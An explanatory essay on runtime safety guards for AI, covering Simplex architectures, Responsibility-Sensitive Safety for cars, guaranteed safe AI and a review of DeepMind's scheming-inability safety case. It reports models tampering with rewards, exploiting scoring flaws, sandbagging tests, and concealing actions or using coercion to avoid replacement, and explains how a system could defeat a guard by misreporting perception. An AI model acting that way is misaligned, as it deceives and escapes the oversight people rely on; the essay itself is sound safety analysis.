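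Bloomfield and Rushby propose that an AI checker should differ from the system it monitors and be demonstrably more reliable. Someone then has to show that an AI model is reliable, which is the task Bloomfield and Rushby hoped to avoid. This may still be easier to show for a checker, because it only has to accept or reject. For some problems, conventional software can do the checking. For example, producing a delivery schedule may require AI, but a simple program can confirm that no driver has to be in two places at once.

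Their conclusion that engineers should "stop trying to align AI models" goes further than the argument supports. In the same paper they call internal improvements to models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. The formula for remaining harm supports continuing these improvements because, if a guard's catch rate stays the same, halving the model's errors also halves the errors that get through.

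They also thought the urgent danger came from general-purpose systems only slightly more capable than those of October 2025. The British test in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations, supports that priority. Their view that human-level general intelligence was still far off is harder to defend after another year of rapid progress.

### How a runtime guard decides when to take over

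The Simplex architecture, a common design for a runtime guard, has three parts. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, does the ordinary work, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A safety controller does much less, such as braking to a stop, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module checks what the complex controller is about to do and hands control to the safety controller when necessary. Auto GCAS on the F-16 follows the same design, with the pilot as the complex controller.

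The hard part is choosing when to switch to the safety controller, because a system can be within all its limits and already be certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph, which can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for whatever might change before its next check.

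For a car approaching a wall, the rule is to switch when

$$d \le \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\,\Delta t$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the car's speed, $b$ is the safety controller's braking rate and $\Delta t$ is the time between checks. The first term is the distance the car needs to stop, and the second is how far it travels before the next check. A car travelling at its top speed of 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. With ten checks a second, it needs another 2 metres in reserve, so the module must switch to the safety controller at 42 metres. A car that could still accelerate would need a larger reserve.

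The guarantee does not depend on how the complex controller works, so a company can update that controller without verifying the guard again. This would have helped Waymo, whose cars began to pull away from stopped school buses too early after a software update. The update would not have changed a separate guard that held the car still while the bus's lights flashed, although that guard would have needed to recognise the lights.

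*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks backup plans during operation, so engineers do not have to verify the safety controller in advance. The system follows a new command only if it has a backup plan that has already passed the check, and otherwise carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

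Any such proof assumes that the guard is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the decision module or the safety controller, the protection is lost. Safeguards in chemical plants must likewise be independent of the systems they guard.

The guard also needs correct measurements. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit of runtime monitoring. A monitor can check a car's behaviour against its sensor readings, but it cannot check those readings against the actual road. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because the terrain is mapped and does not move, whereas a guard for a car has to locate other vehicles and people.

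### A formal rule for following another car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a guard for a car could enforce. The three engineers, who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, wanted rules they could prove because test driving cannot establish a very low risk. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and changing one line of its planning software would mean starting again. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, less than 1% of that distance.

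RSS begins with five rules that most driving instructors would accept. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. The engineers then turned each rule into mathematics. For the first, they asked how far behind another car a driver must stay to be able to stop even in a bad case. In that case, the front car brakes hard, the rear car is still accelerating when this happens, and it then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

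$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v_r + at)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

The symbols are:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $t$: the rear car's response time
- $a$: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- $b_r$: the least the rear car will brake afterwards
- $b_f$: the most the front car will brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

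Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 or more. The front car brakes at 8 at most. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
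| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 83 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance. The rear car must then react within its response time and brake at the stated rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the situation is dangerous. In Simplex terms, the safe distance marks the edge of the recoverable states, and the prescribed braking is the safety controller.

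The proof works by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula ensures that the rear car still has just enough room for the prescribed response, so it either restores the gap or stops without a collision. The same argument then repeats for as long as the car drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

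### What the proof assumes

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, and the engineers based their idea of cause on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The car may still be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. If all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

One assumption behind the 43-metre gap is that the driver in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If that driver brakes at 10, the gap is about 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front one at about 14 mph. A designer could allow for any possible braking, but cars would then have to stay 68 metres apart, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would disrupt the normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values. People would therefore still decide how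 much risk to accept, but once, in advance, rather than in the second before a crash.

The proof also assumes that the measured speeds and gap are correct. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 10%, the rule returns 38 metres instead of 43. If it does not detect the car, the rule never applies. Uber's software in Tempe did not identify Elaine Herzberg as being in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so even a perfect distance rule would not have triggered braking earlier.

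To limit such errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. If each system makes a dangerous error in one hour out of about 30,000, and the errors are independent, both make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that one system is this reliable takes roughly 95,000 hours without a dangerous error. But a correlation of 0.01 between the two systems' errors would make joint failures about 300 times as frequent. Fog, glare or an unusual object could easily cause that much correlation.

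Bloomfield and Rushby point out that RSS relies on the main system's own perception. A guard built this way can correct a bad driving decision, but it will repeat any mistake the main system makes about what is on the road. They suggest placing less trust in perception by using different kinds of sensors and methods, and by dividing the operating domain into much smaller ones.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes changing what a perception component reports. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the component should report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown". This is useful only if the software that receives the report becomes more cautious. Uber's software sometimes labelled Herzberg an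 unknown object and then assumed that she would stay still.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed extending guarantees of this kind to AI in general. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The following-distance rule is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification is not to hit the car in front, and its proof is the argument by induction.

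Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative". Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs, which helps with the verifier. The other two parts have been harder. Zheng and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that formal verification still faces severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to large AI models. They propose a more modest plan, in which the AI would help to build an explicit description of the scene and suggest specifications, conventional tools would check its suggestions, and a Simplex guard would monitor the vehicle in operation. Engineers would prove properties only of the parts simple enough to allow it. The plan is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots, and they have not yet tested it as a whole.

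A more basic objection is that nobody can fully specify safe behaviour in an open-ended field. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The gap grows when the surroundings are unpredictable, when the system is complex, and when it takes over decisions from people who understood the context. *Science of Safe AI* illustrates the role of context with the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. A safe following distance can be calculated with a formula and four assumed values, but there is no accepted formula for telling a frightened patient the truth without misleading them.

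This objection rules out a complete guarantee, but a partial specification can still be useful. The pharmacy can forbid a combination of two drugs without defining good advice, and a company can forbid an agent to delete other people's files without defining good programming. The tests of coding agents also showed that an automatic check catches far more once someone has written such limits down.

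### A competent system can use its knowledge badly

The discussion so far has treated harm as a mistake, but an AI system may also pursue the wrong aim skilfully. A model that can predict which drug combinations are dangerous could use that knowledge to avoid harm or to cause it. Kasneci and Kasneci review evidence that some models have exploited flaws in how researchers scored them and that, in a few experiments, models tampered with the reward itself. In controlled simulations, leading models under pressure concealed what they were doing or tried coercion to avoid being replaced. These experiments show that good conduct under one form of monitoring may not continue under another, though they do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

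Putting more domain knowledge into the model does not answer this objection, and it may make a badly directed model more effective. Kasneci and Kasneci would therefore have the model propose actions and have rules outside the model decide whether to authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically. A person would confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. The system would refuse by default if it was unclear who had issued an instruction. Unless medium-risk actions were rare, the people confirming them would face the same approval fatigue that users did with the old prompts in Claude Code.

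A runtime guard has an advantage here because its guarantee holds whatever the complex controller is trying to do. A car with a working RSS guard would keep its distance even if its main software were trying to cause a collision. But the guard prevents only the harms in its specification. The same software could keep a safe distance from every car and still drive a passenger somewhere they did not want to go. It could also defeat the guard by misreporting the positions of other cars, if the guard relied on it for perception. An ordinary fault would cause such an error only by chance, but a capable system with a harmful aim might cause it deliberately.

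### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind took another approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing bad aims, rather than trying to prove that its aims were good. The company reasoned that causing such harm would require both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

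*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) critiques the safety case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They included Robin Bloomfield and used a method he had developed with Rushby, so the review is not independent support for Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests, but could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

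One of the reviewers' main criticisms concerns human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied that the company had not described this supervision in practical terms and that an employee is a poor comparison for a model. A model works faster and on a larger scale, its copies may all make the same mistake, and it can produce more than people can read. Its supervisors are also subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure, and its output may manipulate them.

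The reviewers gave two examples of severe damage that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The examples show that one change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage before anyone reacts, although both were accidents and so do not show that a saboteur could have done the same. A model with bad aims might need only one such change.

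The reviewers also objected that DeepMind relied on product assurance alone, meaning evidence about the model itself. Regulators of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices also expect evidence about how a company develops a product, manages changes to it and responds to problems. Tests show how a model performs on particular tasks at one moment. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked stealth ability in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could in the tests, and a model that understood their purpose might have had a reason to do badly.

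A safety case based on inability also stops holding as models improve. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to strengthen the abilities that models must lack for the argument to work. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance what behaviour would make the case invalid.
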